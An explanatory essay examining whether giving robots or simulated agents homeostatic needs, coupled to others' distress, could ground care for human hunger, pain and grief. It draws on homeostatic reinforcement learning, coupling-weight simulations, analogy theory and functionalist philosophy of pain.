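# Can a machine's own needs ground concern for human hunger, pain and grief?

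## What are machine needs, and why might they make a machine care?

Homeostasis is the process by which a system keeps its internal conditions within the range it needs to keep working or living. A human body holds its core temperature near 37 °C and keeps blood sugar and salt within narrow limits. When one of these drifts, the body corrects it through reflexes, such as shivering, and through behaviour, such as putting on a coat or looking for food. Machines can do something similar. In the mid-twentieth century, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, an electrical device that returned to a stable state after a disturbance. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger when the battery runs low is another example.

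Over roughly the past decade, a few neuroscientists and roboticists have proposed giving a robot or software agent internal conditions to maintain, such as charge, temperature and an undamaged body, and making its ability to function depend on them. They hope such an agent could come to care about people, because it would have needs of its own to guide it.

### The vocabulary of need

Most of the terms come from physiology and control engineering. A regulated variable is an internal quantity that an agent acts to keep near a target, called its set point. For the vacuum cleaner, the regulated variable might be battery charge, with a set point of 80 per cent. Interoception is the sensing of one's own body, which includes the vacuum cleaner's battery gauge but not the camera pointed at the carpet. Drive is a number that is zero when all the regulated variables are at their set points and grows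 as they move away.

Machine distress is a high drive that changes what the machine does, as when the vacuum cleaner stops cleaning a room halfway through. The term doesn't imply that the robot feels anything. Some researchers think the right kind of body could give rise to feeling, and others leave the question open.

Empathy comes in two kinds. Cognitive empathy is knowing what state another is in, and affective empathy is having one's own state changed by the other's. A nurse who reads a chart and concludes that the patient is in pain has cognitive empathy. If the sight of the patient makes her wince, she has affective empathy as well. A person can have the first kind without the second. A con artist, for example, may be excellent at recognizing what his victims feel without being moved by it.

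### Reward as relief

A number that measures need does not yet tell a machine what to do about it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, supplied that part while trying to join two theories of animal behaviour. Older models of physiological regulation explained simple corrections (the animal is short of glucose, so it eats) but not how an animal learns a long chain of actions that ends in food. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to repeat those that bring a high numerical reward, explained the learning but took the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin defined the reward as the fall in drive. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, who built simulated agents on this rule, write it as

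r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

where Dₜ is the drive before a step, Dₜ₊₁ the drive after it, and β a positive constant that sets the scale.

Suppose an agent regulates only its battery charge, drive is the square of the charge's distance from the set point, and β is 1. Moving from 0.4 below the set point to 0.1 below it cuts drive from 0.16 to 0.01, for a reward of 0.15. The same 0.3 of charge earns more when the battery is emptier: going from 0.8 below to 0.5 below brings 0.39. When the battery is only 0.1 below the set point, adding 0.3 carries the charge 0.2 past it, and the reward is −0.03. Food is likewise worth more to a hungry animal than to a fed one, and this pattern follows from the rule without anyone having to specify it.

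A real body regulates many variables at once. Keramati and Gutkin treat them as the axes of a space in which the body's current condition is one point and its ideal condition is another. Drive is a single number that measures how far apart the two points are. The formula for drive has two adjustable exponents, and with suitable values, a large deficit on one axis lowers the reward for correcting another, much as severe thirst can take away interest in food.

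The agent also has to value future rewards less than present ones. Suppose it lets its charge fall from the set point to 0.4 below and then recharges fully. It loses 0.16 on the way down and gains 0.16 on the way up. If it weighs both equally, the total is zero, the same as if it had stayed at the set point, however low the battery got. If it multiplies the later reward by 0.9, the total is −0.016, so it does worse than if it had stayed at the set point. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, in general, when an agent discounts the future, the behaviour that collects the most reward also minimises discounted deviations from the set point.

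Such agents also learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin reproduce an older experiment in simulation. Each day, animals received a warning cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had begun correcting for the expected drop.

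All of this is a theory of self-maintenance. Every quantity in it describes one body, so an agent that follows it perfectly has no reason to feed others unless doing so helps it feed itself.

### Bodies that can come to harm

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) gave the idea its best-known form. Man and Damasio, neuroscientists then at the University of Southern California, object that the usual definition of machine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are. A chess program's goals come from its makers, whereas a living thing has at least one goal that nobody assigned to it, staying alive. In creatures with minds, feelings reflect how well they are doing at this and guide their behaviour accordingly. Man and Damasio suggest that a machine with something resembling homeostasis might acquire a comparable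 source of motivation. They also expect it to cope better in unfamiliar surroundings, since it could work out its own solutions to threats that no programmer foresaw.

Engineers normally make a robot reliable by making it tough and then looking after it, which leaves the robot very little to regulate. Man and Damasio want to start instead by "introducing vulnerability", a phrase Nerdist quotes from their paper. They have in mind bodies of soft material, full of sensors, that can be cut and punctured. They mention an existing stretchy skin that contains droplets of liquid metal. When the skin tears, the droplets rupture and the surface conducts electricity differently, which gives the robot a signal of the damage. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes how deep learning would then tie such inner signals to what the robot sees and hears, so that the robot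 could connect outside events with its own condition.

Yoshida and Man use "vulnerability" to mean that an agent's condition affects its ability to look after itself, so self-care gets harder as its condition worsens. A person who has not eaten for a week, for example, is worse at finding food. A robot vacuum cleaner has homeostasis but hardly any vulnerability, because it drives about as well at 20 per cent charge as at 80.

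In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio (2025), express a similar idea in terms of reinforcement learning. An agent is sensitive to some part of its world if that part can alter the agent's sensors, its moving parts or its way of choosing actions. Their example is a simulated agent that needs a certain resource to keep its eyesight sharp. The agent is vulnerable to the extent that this sensitivity can push it towards a terminal state, in which its actions have no effect and no outside reset can bring it back. They call agents that face such states mortal. It is not clear whether a robot whose makers keep a backup would qualify, though the team say the agent's own inability to get out is what counts.

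Damasio and Man also applied for a patent, *Design of Machines with Feeling Analogues* (2021), on a machine with a soft housing, sensors in and around it, and a neural network that works out the machine's "homeostasis level" and adjusts its current task accordingly. A robot with a torn housing would take a more careful route than an intact one, because another knock would do it more harm. In a second example, which is purely software, a network that reads handwritten digits simulates an organism that eats them. Zeros and ones both give the organism energy, but zeros damp its simulated nervous system and ones excite it. These effects change the slope of the network's internal functions, so what the organism eats alters the network that judges the next digit. USC received the patent, Damasio and Man's *Machines with feeling analogues* (2024), in October 2024. The application's claims and system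 description cover how the machine looks after itself and do not mention anyone else's needs.

### Where other people come in

Man and Damasio propose two rules for robots, "feel good" and "feel empathy". Science News quotes them as expecting ethical behaviour from a robot with "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others". Somebody has to build in that link, because it does not grow out of homeostasis. Their prediction also assumes that the robot has genuine feelings, but in their conclusion, quoted by Nerdist, they allow that such machines might never have full inner experience and could still gain from acting "as if they have feeling".

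In numbers the link is simple. Yoshida and Man add the other agent's drive to the agent's own:

D = D(self) + w × D(other)

The coupling weight, w, sets how much the other agent's distress adds to an agent's own drive. Suppose w is 0.5 and drive is again the squared deviation from the set point. An agent 0.1 below its set point, with a partner 0.4 below, has a drive of 0.01 + 0.08, or 0.09. If it feeds the partner until the partner is only 0.1 below, its drive falls to 0.015 and it receives a reward of 0.075, although its own battery has not changed. If w were zero, it would receive no reward. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, helping emerged only when the agents had this coupling.

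Researchers who argue for coupling, rather than just making machines better at reading people, draw on a comparison with human sociopathy. Yoshida and Man cite a 2023 paper by Christov-Moore and colleagues for the division between cognitive and affective empathy. Artificial empathy has mostly meant recognition and performance, as when a system identifies sadness and produces a sympathetic sentence. A sociopath can do the same and still do harm, because the other person's pain does not trouble him. These researchers therefore call for an AI that is artificially vulnerable and "fully" empathic, with affect as well as recognition. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a USC article, Crable quotes Damasio's more recent statement that an empathic AI must plan and behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

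Crable's article also reports some limited evidence. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student at USC, found it easy to prompt chatbots into psychopathic, manipulative or narcissistic personas, while prompts for the opposite left them "kind of neutral". She was prompting models that developers had already trained and released, with no vulnerable machine for comparison, so her finding cannot show whether vulnerability would help.

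The sociopathy comparison gives a reason to think that recognising distress is not enough to prevent harm, but not that only a machine with needs of its own could do better. Some researchers do hypothesise that a robot can behave ethically towards people only if it can empathise with them, according to the review *Artificial consciousness*. But a programmer could make an agent with no regulated variables give weight to human welfare, so anyone who thinks needs are indispensable has to explain what they add.

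Crable describes one way to give an AI needs. The AI would treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health", which undesired actions would upset and good actions would steady. Yoshida and Man hold that regulated variables are not arbitrary, since the agent's ability to function depends on them. But a variable that drops whenever the machine does something its designers dislike is arbitrary, whatever its label. It works as an ordinary penalty, so this approach adds very little, and there is no particular reason to compare the variable with hunger or injury.

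Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, expects empathy to develop. His field, cognitive developmental robotics, models how infants acquire mental abilities and tries the models out in simulations and robots. Asada (2019), in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots*, sets out a hypothesis in five steps:

1. Engineers embed a nervous system for pain in a robot, so that it can feel pain.
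2. The robot develops a mirror neuron system, through which it may feel pain in others.
3. Emotional contagion, emotional empathy, cognitive empathy and sympathy or compassion develop inside it.
4. A proto-morality emerges.
5. The robot could be a moral agent, and also something to which others owe moral consideration.

Another version of the paper, Asada's *Artificial Pain*, adds a legal system for robots as a sixth step.

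Mirror neurons are nerve cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another perform the same act. Asada relies on a model by Nagai and colleagues for the robot equivalent. In the model, a young robot with blurry vision cannot tell its own movements from its caregiver's, so it links the sight of either to the same motor commands. As its vision sharpens, it learns to tell the two apart, but the early links remain, so seeing someone else move still activates its own motor system. Asada thinks this mirroring could extend from actions to emotions, including pain. His robot would store its painful experiences together with their causes. When it saw a person in a painful situation, it would share the pain, recall a similar experience, and use that memory to reduce the person's pain. In this scheme, emotional contagion develops before a full distinction between self and others.

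Only part of this exists so far. Asada has a soft touch sensor that distinguishes a rub from a hammer blow, and models of several intermediate stages. He writes that the generation of moral behaviour is, for now, "the story of fantasy".

Christov-Moore and colleagues try to derive care without building in a link between the agent and others. They reason that a mortal agent that plans far ahead does best by keeping many possible futures within its control. They call this control empowerment and measure it with information theory. Other agents can add to or reduce those futures, so the agent benefits from keeping capable partners in working order. If it can predict and coordinate with a partner reliably enough, it might also include that partner in its model of itself, and then look after both.

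This argument is theoretical, with a framework for testing it, and it seems to explain concern for partners better than concern for patients. The team name eldercare first among the settings where machines will have to provide reliable care. A bedridden man with dementia is hard to predict and coordinate with, and he adds little to what a robot can do. If the robot's concern for him depends on his usefulness to it, it will have little reason to care about him.

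### The argument in five steps

The proposals that rest on shared distress need the same five things to be true.

1. The machine has a need, meaning a regulated variable on which its functioning depends.
2. It registers distress when that variable strays from its set point.
3. It recognises a similar state in a person.
4. The person's state moves it, in the sense that its own drive rises.
5. It helps, and in relieving the person lowers its own drive.

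Engineers can already build the beginning of this, at least in a minimal form. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), which takes up Damasio's view that feelings depend on having a body, counts a Roomba returning to its charging station as a machine that handles a distressed state. The fourth step is largely a design decision, in which somebody sets the coupling weight above zero or tries to arrange an upbringing that has the same effect. The last step depends on skill, since a robot can be moved by a person's trouble and still fail to help.

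If a robot could learn what people need from a large set of labelled examples or by asking them, its own need to recharge would not help it recognise their needs. It can recognise a person's distress through its own only if the two states correspond.

Yoshida and Man's method for reading another agent's state assumes that the two agents are alike. Each simulated agent displays an expression, a stand-in for a face, that depends on its internal state. An agent learns from its own case to infer state from expression, then applies what it has learned to its partner. This works because the programmers gave both agents the same rule for turning states into expressions. Yoshida and Man acknowledge that they assume "some level of physiological similarity", and they compare their agents to animals of the same species.

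A robot and a human share no such rule. Also, a decoder that has learned only from battery levels can return only a battery level. Given a woman doubled over with a kidney stone, or a widower who has stopped cooking, it will still return some amount of charge. A robot relying on that reading might offer each of them a meal, even though she is in pain and he is grieving.

A defender could reply that the match need not be so specific. Drive combines many variables into one number, and *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* treats distress in a similarly general way, as a cry signalling that homeostasis and survival are at risk. A robot might then detect that a person's drive is high without knowing which variable is out of range. That could be enough to motivate the robot but not enough for it to help, because what lowers a drive depends on what raised it. Food, for example, would not relieve a burn.

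The general version also assumes that human suffering consists of variables being out of range. This is at least plausible for hunger, since a hungry body lacks fuel much as a drained battery lacks charge. Bodily pain often accompanies damage, and machines can be damaged too, but that doesn't establish that a damage signal functions as pain does. Grief is harder still to explain this way, because it is unclear which variable is out of range in a bereaved person or what a robot could provide to restore it.

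## What must match before one being's distress can inform concern for another?

A machine variable offered as the counterpart, or analogue, of a human need can resemble that need in some of the five respects that matter and differ in others. These respects are easy to tell apart in an example unrelated to ethics, a thirsty person and a liquid-cooled computer that is low on coolant.

| Kind of correspondence | Thirsty person | Computer low on coolant |
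|---|---|---|
| Quantity sensed | Mainly the concentration of the blood | The height of liquid in a tank |
| Control structure (set point, urgency, interaction with other needs) | Thirst builds gradually and, when severe, crowds out other wants | An alarm trips at a fixed level |
| Causes, consequences and remedies | Heat and sweating bring it on, confusion and collapse follow, water relieves it | A leak brings it on, overheating and shutdown follow, coolant relieves it |
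| Outward signs | Dry lips, a request for a drink | A blinking light |
| Felt quality | A dry mouth and a craving | Probably none |

Coolant loss in a machine and dehydration in a person have fairly similar causes and consequences, although their quantities and signs have little in common. Both systems lose fluid, cool themselves less well, start to malfunction and recover when refilled. But many coolants contain ethylene glycol, which is poisonous, so a machine that treated a thirsty woman exactly as it treats itself could kill her.

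Transfer means using one's own states to recognise, weigh and respond to a different being's states, and each of these requires a different similarity between the two beings. Recognition depends on outward signs. A being that reads others from its own case needs their signs to go with their states roughly as its own do. Otherwise it has to learn the difference, as a vet learns that a cat in pain may go quiet and hide. It can also misread a sign. Recognition also requires the being to have a variable of its own that plays a part similar to that of the other's state.

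To judge how badly off someone is, the machine needs to know the control structure of the person's need: where its set point lies, how fast urgency rises with distance from that point, and which other needs it overrides. To help, the machine needs to know the causes, consequences and remedies of the distress.

The motivation to help comes from the coupling weight, not from any of the five correspondences. Without coupling, Yoshida and Man's agents did not help even when they could observe a partner's internal state directly. The correspondences determine whether an agent that does act will act on the right thing.

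Whether two beings sense the same physical quantity matters only where it affects the remedy, since a tank gauge and a blood sensor can do the same job. A robot could also, in principle, recognise, weigh and relieve distress without feeling anything. Whether this would count as concern is a separate question.

### What a good analogy keeps

In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) considers the comparison of an electric battery to a reservoir. People take it to mean that each stores energy and releases it to power something else, not that batteries are wet. Pointing out that both tend to be cylindrical would not strengthen the comparison. Gentner explains this by distinguishing attributes, which describe one thing (large, yellow), from relations, which connect two or more (collides with, revolves around). In an analogy, we pair the objects of a familiar domain with those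 of a less familiar one, discard their attributes and try to preserve their relations.

An analogy doesn't carry over every relation. The sun is both hotter and more massive than its planets, but people who hear that an atom is like the solar system apply only the difference in mass to the nucleus and the electron. Gentner explains this by a principle she calls systematicity, that people favour relations belonging to a system connected by higher-order relations such as "causes". The difference in mass belongs to such a system, along with attraction, distance and orbit, but the difference in temperature does not. If the attraction between sun and planet weakened, the distance would grow, and if the planet were the heavier of the two, the sun would revolve around it.

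In one set of studies, Gentner asked people to write out what comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" meant, and judges classed each statement as describing an attribute or a relation. More statements described relations than attributes, and people gave the highest aptness ratings to the comparisons they had described with the most relational information. Four decades later, in *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) reports general agreement that analogy works by aligning relations.

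The mapping matches the thirsty woman to the computer that needs coolant, and water to coolant, because the two liquids play the same causal role. An agent that followed the mapping would bring her water. If it brought her coolant, it would be copying an object from the computer's situation instead of replacing it with its counterpart. So a comparison can still work when the materials differ, as long as the agent knows which things correspond.

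A well-structured analogy can still mislead. A computer that has shut itself down can wait a month for coolant. Someone who compares it to a woman without water could infer that she can also wait a month, when she would die within days. Gentner's theory describes how people arrive at such inferences, and she treats whether to accept them as a separate judgement.

Her theory also covers comparisons that are not analogies. In a literal similarity, nearly everything carries across, including attributes. Yoshida and Man's agents are close to that because they share one design. In a mere appearance match, such as "A sunflower looks like the sun", the two things share attributes but no relations. A robot that winces and shouts when someone hits it may resemble a hurt child in just this way. In an abstraction, such as "The hydrogen atom is a central force system", one side is a general system with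 no particulars to leave out of the mapping. Describing a robot and a widower as two regulators with high drive is also an abstraction, so it doesn't show what either of them needs.

### Lewis's Martian

Some philosophers would go further and argue that a machine state with the same role as pain would actually be pain. This view follows from functionalism, which defines mental states by what causes them and what they cause. Functionalism allows different physical systems to produce the same mental state, a possibility philosophers call multiple realizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which different kinds of brain, or even electronic states, might produce.

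The best-known argument for putting role before material is in the American philosopher David Lewis's 1980 essay "Mad Pain and Martian Pain". Lewis imagines a Martian who reacts to injury as humans do and tries as hard to stop the pain, but whose mind is hydraulic. When he is in pain, cavities in his feet inflate. Lewis also imagines a madman, a human who has the usual nerve activity but responds by thinking about mathematics and snapping his fingers, and who has no wish to stop the pain. Lewis finds it implausible to deny that either is in pain. But the Martian could not be in pain if pain were simply a type of human nerve activity, and the madman would not be if it were simply whatever plays the usual role in a given individual.

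His solution, as *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* (Alward, 2004) describes it, has two stages. First, a state is pain for a population if it has the typical causes and effects of pain in nearly all its members. Second, an individual is in pain if it is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. The Martian's inflated feet count as pain because they have those causes and effects among Martians, and the madman's nerve activity counts because it has them among humans.

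Lewis (1994) later extended the point to machines in *Reduction of Mind*. He allows that currents on a silicon chip, or even the movements of an enormous collection of beer cans, might fill a mental role, and that a state which fits the role imperfectly may still count as that mental state. *Against Coercion* (2026) applies the same reasoning to current AI and concludes that internal states functionally identical to human beliefs and desires would be beliefs and desires.

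If this is right, being made of silicon does not rule out a machine's being in pain. But Lewis stipulates that his Martian's state has the whole role of pain, including its effects on the rest of his mind. A robot's damage signal that slows its motors and changes its route has only a small part of that role, so Lewis's example gives little support to the claim that the robot is in pain.

Even if pain plays the same role in two beings, one may not be able to help the other. Aspirin works on human chemistry, whereas the Martian would presumably need his feet drained. A human doctor could recognise his pain and take it as seriously as her own, but she would have to learn how his body works before she could relieve it.

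It is also difficult to decide which population is the appropriate one. Lewis considers whether the population is ours, whether the individual belongs to it and is typical of it, and whether it is a natural kind, such as a species. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide, and a Materialistic Trilemma*, points out that on this view a madman could end his pain without any change in his own body, by killing everyone unlike himself. He would then be typical, and the state that had been pain might now be hunger.

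Alward objects that robots of one design, unlike human beings, are not a natural kind. To judge a robot by the standards of similar robots rather than by human nerve activity, Lewis has to give more weight to being typical than to being human. Alward argues that the madman's case requires the opposite ranking. Lewis's account is therefore weakest for machines, though the intuition about the Martian does not depend on that account.

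Lewis does not treat felt quality as additional to role and material. "To have pain and to feel pain are one and the same," he writes at the end of the essay. In his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) argues that knowing what an experience is like consists of abilities. Someone who has tasted Vegemite can recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether she would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lectures on Vegemite's chemistry would not give anyone these abilities. Lewis compares people to a device that combines a data bank with a pattern recogniser, which makes a template of each pattern it encounters. A device that has only a description of a pattern has the information but no template.

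This gives the advocates of machines with needs a fairly good argument. A robot that has been in a state might have a template for it, while one that hasn't has only a description. But a template formed from low charge helps with a human need only as far as that need corresponds to low charge.

People disagree about whether a state's role and material settle how it feels, and about how detailed the match in role has to be. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) leaves open whether a digital system could have the organisation that consciousness requires, and advises researchers not to rely on what a system says about itself.

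### How much detail the role should include

The main reply to Lewis is that his view depends on how finely one describes the role. Ned Block, another American philosopher, makes the point with a deliberately crude theory of pain in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). Suppose skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. A functionalist definition removes the words "pain" and "worry" but keeps the causal pattern. Something is then in pain if it has a state that skin damage causes and that produces both an "ouch" and a second state, which wrinkles the brow. Block observes that it would be easy to build a machine that feels no pain but has artificial skin, a brow, a tape recording of "ouch" and two internal states connected in this way.

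Block uses the term "liberalism" for the error of crediting things with mental states they lack. The theories behind the machine proposals can lead to this error too. If a need is any state that arises when a variable leaves its target and triggers a correction, then a toilet cistern needs water whenever its level falls and the valve opens to refill it.

Adding detail excludes the cistern but can lead to the opposite error of denying mental states to beings that have them, which Block calls chauvinism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes how a biological functionalist might hold that pain has to affect hormones and other variables of bodily regulation. On that definition, no present-day robot has anything like pain, and Lewis's Martian may not either. Block argues that no version of functionalism avoids both errors.

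Evidence from neuroscience has made the fine-grained description harder to dismiss. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that the brain's information processing is intertwined with its metabolism, so few materials other than living cells could do everything brain tissue does. Cao also recounts Bechtel and Mundale's argument that people who say humans and octopuses share pain despite having different brains are describing the pain loosely and the brains in detail. If they described both at the same level of detail, the pains and the brains would either both be alike or both differ, depending on how detailed the description was.

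Weiskopf (2020) replies that shared functions do not appear only because we describe mechanisms loosely. He compares the early stages of vision across species and finds that different physical mechanisms converge on the same functions at several levels. Vision may be an easy case, however, because light obeys the same optics for every species, whereas a robot and a human face different dangers and depend on different supplies.

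Theorists disagree about what role pain plays. *The Pain Axis* (2026) lists several candidates besides the feeling itself. Pain might represent a disturbance in the body, represent that disturbance as bad, or command the sufferer to protect the injured part. A damage sensor could match the first description without matching the others.

Using a machine's distress to inform concern for a person requires less than a theory of mind does, because nobody has to decide whether the machine is really in pain. The role that distress plays in the machine needs only enough detail to show how urgent the person's state is and what would relieve it. Block's machine fails this standard too, because its two states don't indicate what to do about a burn, but a robot without hormones might meet it. Cao is more hopeful about narrow capacities like this than about whole minds, because fewer properties have to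 match.

### A need the machine does not have

Suppose a woman's partner has died, she has been eating badly, and she has a small cut on her hand. Suppose also that food, injury and attachment are regulated variables, though this is far from settled for attachment. In made-up numbers, she is 0.2 from her set point for food, 0.1 for injury and 0.9 for attachment. If drive is the sum of the squared deviations, hers is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.86.

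A care robot has analogues for food and injury but nothing for attachment. Even if it reads both perfectly, it registers a drive of 0.05, under 6 per cent of her distress. With a coupling weight of 0.5, it adds 0.025 to its own drive, where a robot with all three analogues would add 0.43. The percentage depends on squaring the deviations, which gives large ones more weight. If drive were the sum of the deviations, the robot would register 0.3 out of 1.2, or a quarter.

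The robot makes her a meal and dresses the cut, earning a total reward of 0.025. It then registers no distress in her and has no further reason to act, although about 94 per cent of her distress remains. A robot with all three analogues would have earned 0.085 just for easing her loss from 0.9 to 0.8, more than for the meal and the bandage together.

The gap also distorts the robot's priorities. Suppose her neighbour has missed lunch and is 0.3 from his set point for food, with no other trouble. The robot correctly registers his drive as 0.09 but registers only 0.05 for her, so it goes to him first, although her distress is more than nine times his.

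The robot's makers might notice that it neglects the bereaved and increase the coupling weight. They would have to raise the weight from 0.5 to 8.6 to bring the robot's response to her up to 0.43. The neighbour's missed lunch would then add 0.774 to the robot's drive instead of 0.045, so he would still take priority over her.

A wrong weight is a different error from a missing need. A robot with all three analogues but a coupling weight of 0.05 would register her full 0.86 but add only 0.043 to its own drive. It would respond too weakly to everyone by the same factor, so it would still put her ahead of the neighbour, and its makers could correct it by changing one number. A weight can also be wrong for a single variable, as when a robot gives injuries a tenth of their proper importance. A missing need resembles a weight of zero on one variable, but raising the weight would do nothing because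 the robot has no reading for it to multiply.

A robot can also have the right needs and the right weight but choose the wrong remedy. Suppose it registers 0.86, adds 0.43, and leaves the woman alone to rest because rest restores its own analogue of attachment. If that does not help her, her drive and the robot's both stay high. The robot gets no reward, so it has a reason to try something else and may eventually learn what works. It may not get the chance if the first attempt does harm, as with the coolant. The robot with the missing need gets no signal to try something else, because by its own measure it has succeeded.

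### Four tests for hunger, pain and grief

If a machine lacks a need for attachment, adding a variable and calling it "attachment" is not enough to supply an analogue, just as calling a penalty "health" does not make it a bodily need. A proposed analogue of hunger, pain or grief has to pass four tests.

1. Presence. The machine has a distinct variable that could follow the human state as it rises and falls, including when the person's other needs are met. A general reading of "high drive" is not enough.
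2. Urgency. The variable becomes pressing, and gives way to other needs or overrides them, in roughly the pattern that the human state does. If the machine ranked a set of people by how badly off they were, its order should largely agree with theirs.
3. Remedy. What relieves the machine, once each part has been replaced by its human counterpart, also relieves the person. The same should hold for what makes things worse.
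4. Grain. The comparison holds in enough detail to exclude a toilet cistern and Block's machine, without requiring human cells or hormones.

The two beings' distress does not have to match in felt quality, because the machine can do its work without felt quality and there is no agreed way to check for it. Their outward signs of distress do not have to match either, since a machine can learn signs that differ from its own.

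An analogue that passes only some of the tests may still be useful. A robot that detected a person's distress and judged its urgency correctly, but didn't know the remedy, could fetch a nurse. A robot that knew the remedy but misjudged the urgency could follow a nurse's list of whom to see first. A robot that fails the test of presence for a particular need can do neither, because its own states give it no sign that anything is wrong.

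## What happened when need-driven agents were given each other's distress?

If the proposals are right, an agent that looks after itself should begin to look after others once their distress counts as its own. The simplest test is to simulate two agents and a supply of food. Yoshida and Man did this in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), where the simulator could pass each agent's internal state directly to the other. Their 2025 paper used the same worlds and added agents that had to infer a partner's state from its expression.

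### Sharing food

The simplest simulated world copies an experiment by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh shared food that only one of them could reach. One agent, the Possessor, has all the food. The other, the Partner, cannot act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy drops to Low with a probability of 0.1 at each step and stays there until the agent gets food. At every step the Possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to High, or passes food to the Partner, which sets the Partner's energy to High. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends for both.

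Yoshida and Man trained four kinds of Possessor:

- None: it senses only its own energy, and its drive depends only on that.
- Cognitive: it also senses the Partner's energy, but its drive stays the same.
- Affective: it cannot sense the Partner's energy, but the Partner's drive counts towards its own with a coupling weight of 0.5.
- Full: it senses the Partner's energy and has the coupled drive as well.

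In the affective condition, the Possessor can learn to pass food even though it cannot sense the Partner's hunger. The simulator calculates the Possessor's reward from the coupled drive, which falls when a hungry Partner gets food, so passing is rewarded.

Possessors in the none and cognitive conditions rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short however long they trained. Those in the affective and full conditions learned to keep both agents going. Affective Possessors passed food very often because they could not tell when the Partner needed it, so the Partner was seldom Low. Full Possessors passed food mostly when the Partner's energy had dropped.

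Coupling makes feeding a Low Partner worthwhile for a Possessor with High energy, because it lowers the Possessor's own drive by more than the expected increase from passing food. In this world an agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.0 when it is Low. Feeding a Low Partner cuts the Partner's drive by about 2.94, which lowers a coupled Possessor's drive by 1.47. While it passes the food, the Possessor has a one-in-ten chance of losing energy, which adds 0.29 to its expected drive. An uncoupled Possessor faces the same increase with no reduction to offset it.

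Yoshida and Man then made helping harder. In the grid world, the Partner sits at the left end of a row of five squares and the food is at the right end, so the Possessor has to pick up food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy is now continuous, with a set point of 0. Each step uses 0.003, a portion of food adds 0.1, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. One portion lasts an agent about 33 steps, and delivering food and returning takes ten, so a competent Possessor has plenty of time to feed both.

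In the two-dimensional world, both agents can move, collect food and share it. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, and only the other agent can save it. At each step, each agent also has a 0.0005 probability of an accident that leaves it immobile. An immobile agent loses 0.001 of energy per step, so it has about 300 steps before it dies. This world therefore has the vulnerability that the proposals call for.

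As before, the agents in both worlds learned to help in the conditions with coupling, but not in the "none" and "cognitive" conditions. Yoshida and Man show one case in which an agent collects a pellet and carries it to its immobile partner, which then starts moving again.

### Why watching was not enough

The failure of the cognitive condition is less surprising than it looks, because eating is always the best move in the food-sharing world for a Possessor whose reward depends only on its own energy. Yoshida and Man show this by mapping every possible transition. If nothing that happens to the Partner affects that reward, information about the Partner can't change the Possessor's best move.

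The Partner's starvation stops the episode for both agents, but this gives a Possessor that eats at every step no motive to prevent it. The reward is the fall in drive, and this Possessor stays High, so it earns nothing from one step to the next and loses nothing when the episode stops.

The two-dimensional world is a fairer test because each agent may later need rescuing itself. But the agents had little reason to plan for this. Their discount factor of 0.99 reduces a reward 300 steps away to about 5 per cent of its value, and a given agent has an accident only once in 2,000 steps on average. A more far-sighted agent might have kept its partner alive out of self-interest. The experiments show that coupling produces helping in these worlds, but not that helping requires coupling.

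In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) acknowledges that his experiment with a smaller model can't show that observation never leads to helping in richer systems. This is because setting the coupling weight to zero removes the only path by which information about the partner could reach the score that determines the agent's actions.

A similar result appears among agents that have no needs. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent predicts what its opponent will do, then scores its options by a weighted average of the two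 payoffs, with weight λ on the opponent's and 1 − λ on its own. Cooperation lasted when λ was high enough for both agents, but better prediction did not produce cooperation when λ was zero.

In the same model, an agent whose concern is not returned can be exploited. Suppose λ is 0.5, so the agent weights its own payoff and its opponent's equally, and the opponent is certain to defect. Cooperating gives the agent 0 and the opponent 5, for a weighted score of 2.5, while defecting gives each of them 1, for a score of 1. The agent therefore keeps cooperating, and the opponent collects 5 points every round. Albarracin and colleagues call this a central limitation of unconditional concern.

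They set λ by hand, just as Yoshida and Man set w, so in both cases the behaviour changed because a programmer made another agent's outcomes count. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the coupling result as the most direct support for their idea that care arises when an agent extends the boundary of its self to include others. However, the Possessor did not extend its own boundary, because Yoshida and Man chose the weight before training began. Their result supports the claim that such a coupling would lead to helping, but it does not show whether an agent would ever form one unprompted.

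If the weight supplies the motive, the agent's own need can add a way to tell how the other agent is doing. Yoshida and Man examined this in their last experiment.

### Reading a partner's expression

Outside a simulator, no agent can look up another's energy level. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent the equivalent of a face, a small neural network with fixed random weights that turns the agent's internal state into five numbers the other agent can see. Both agents have the same network.

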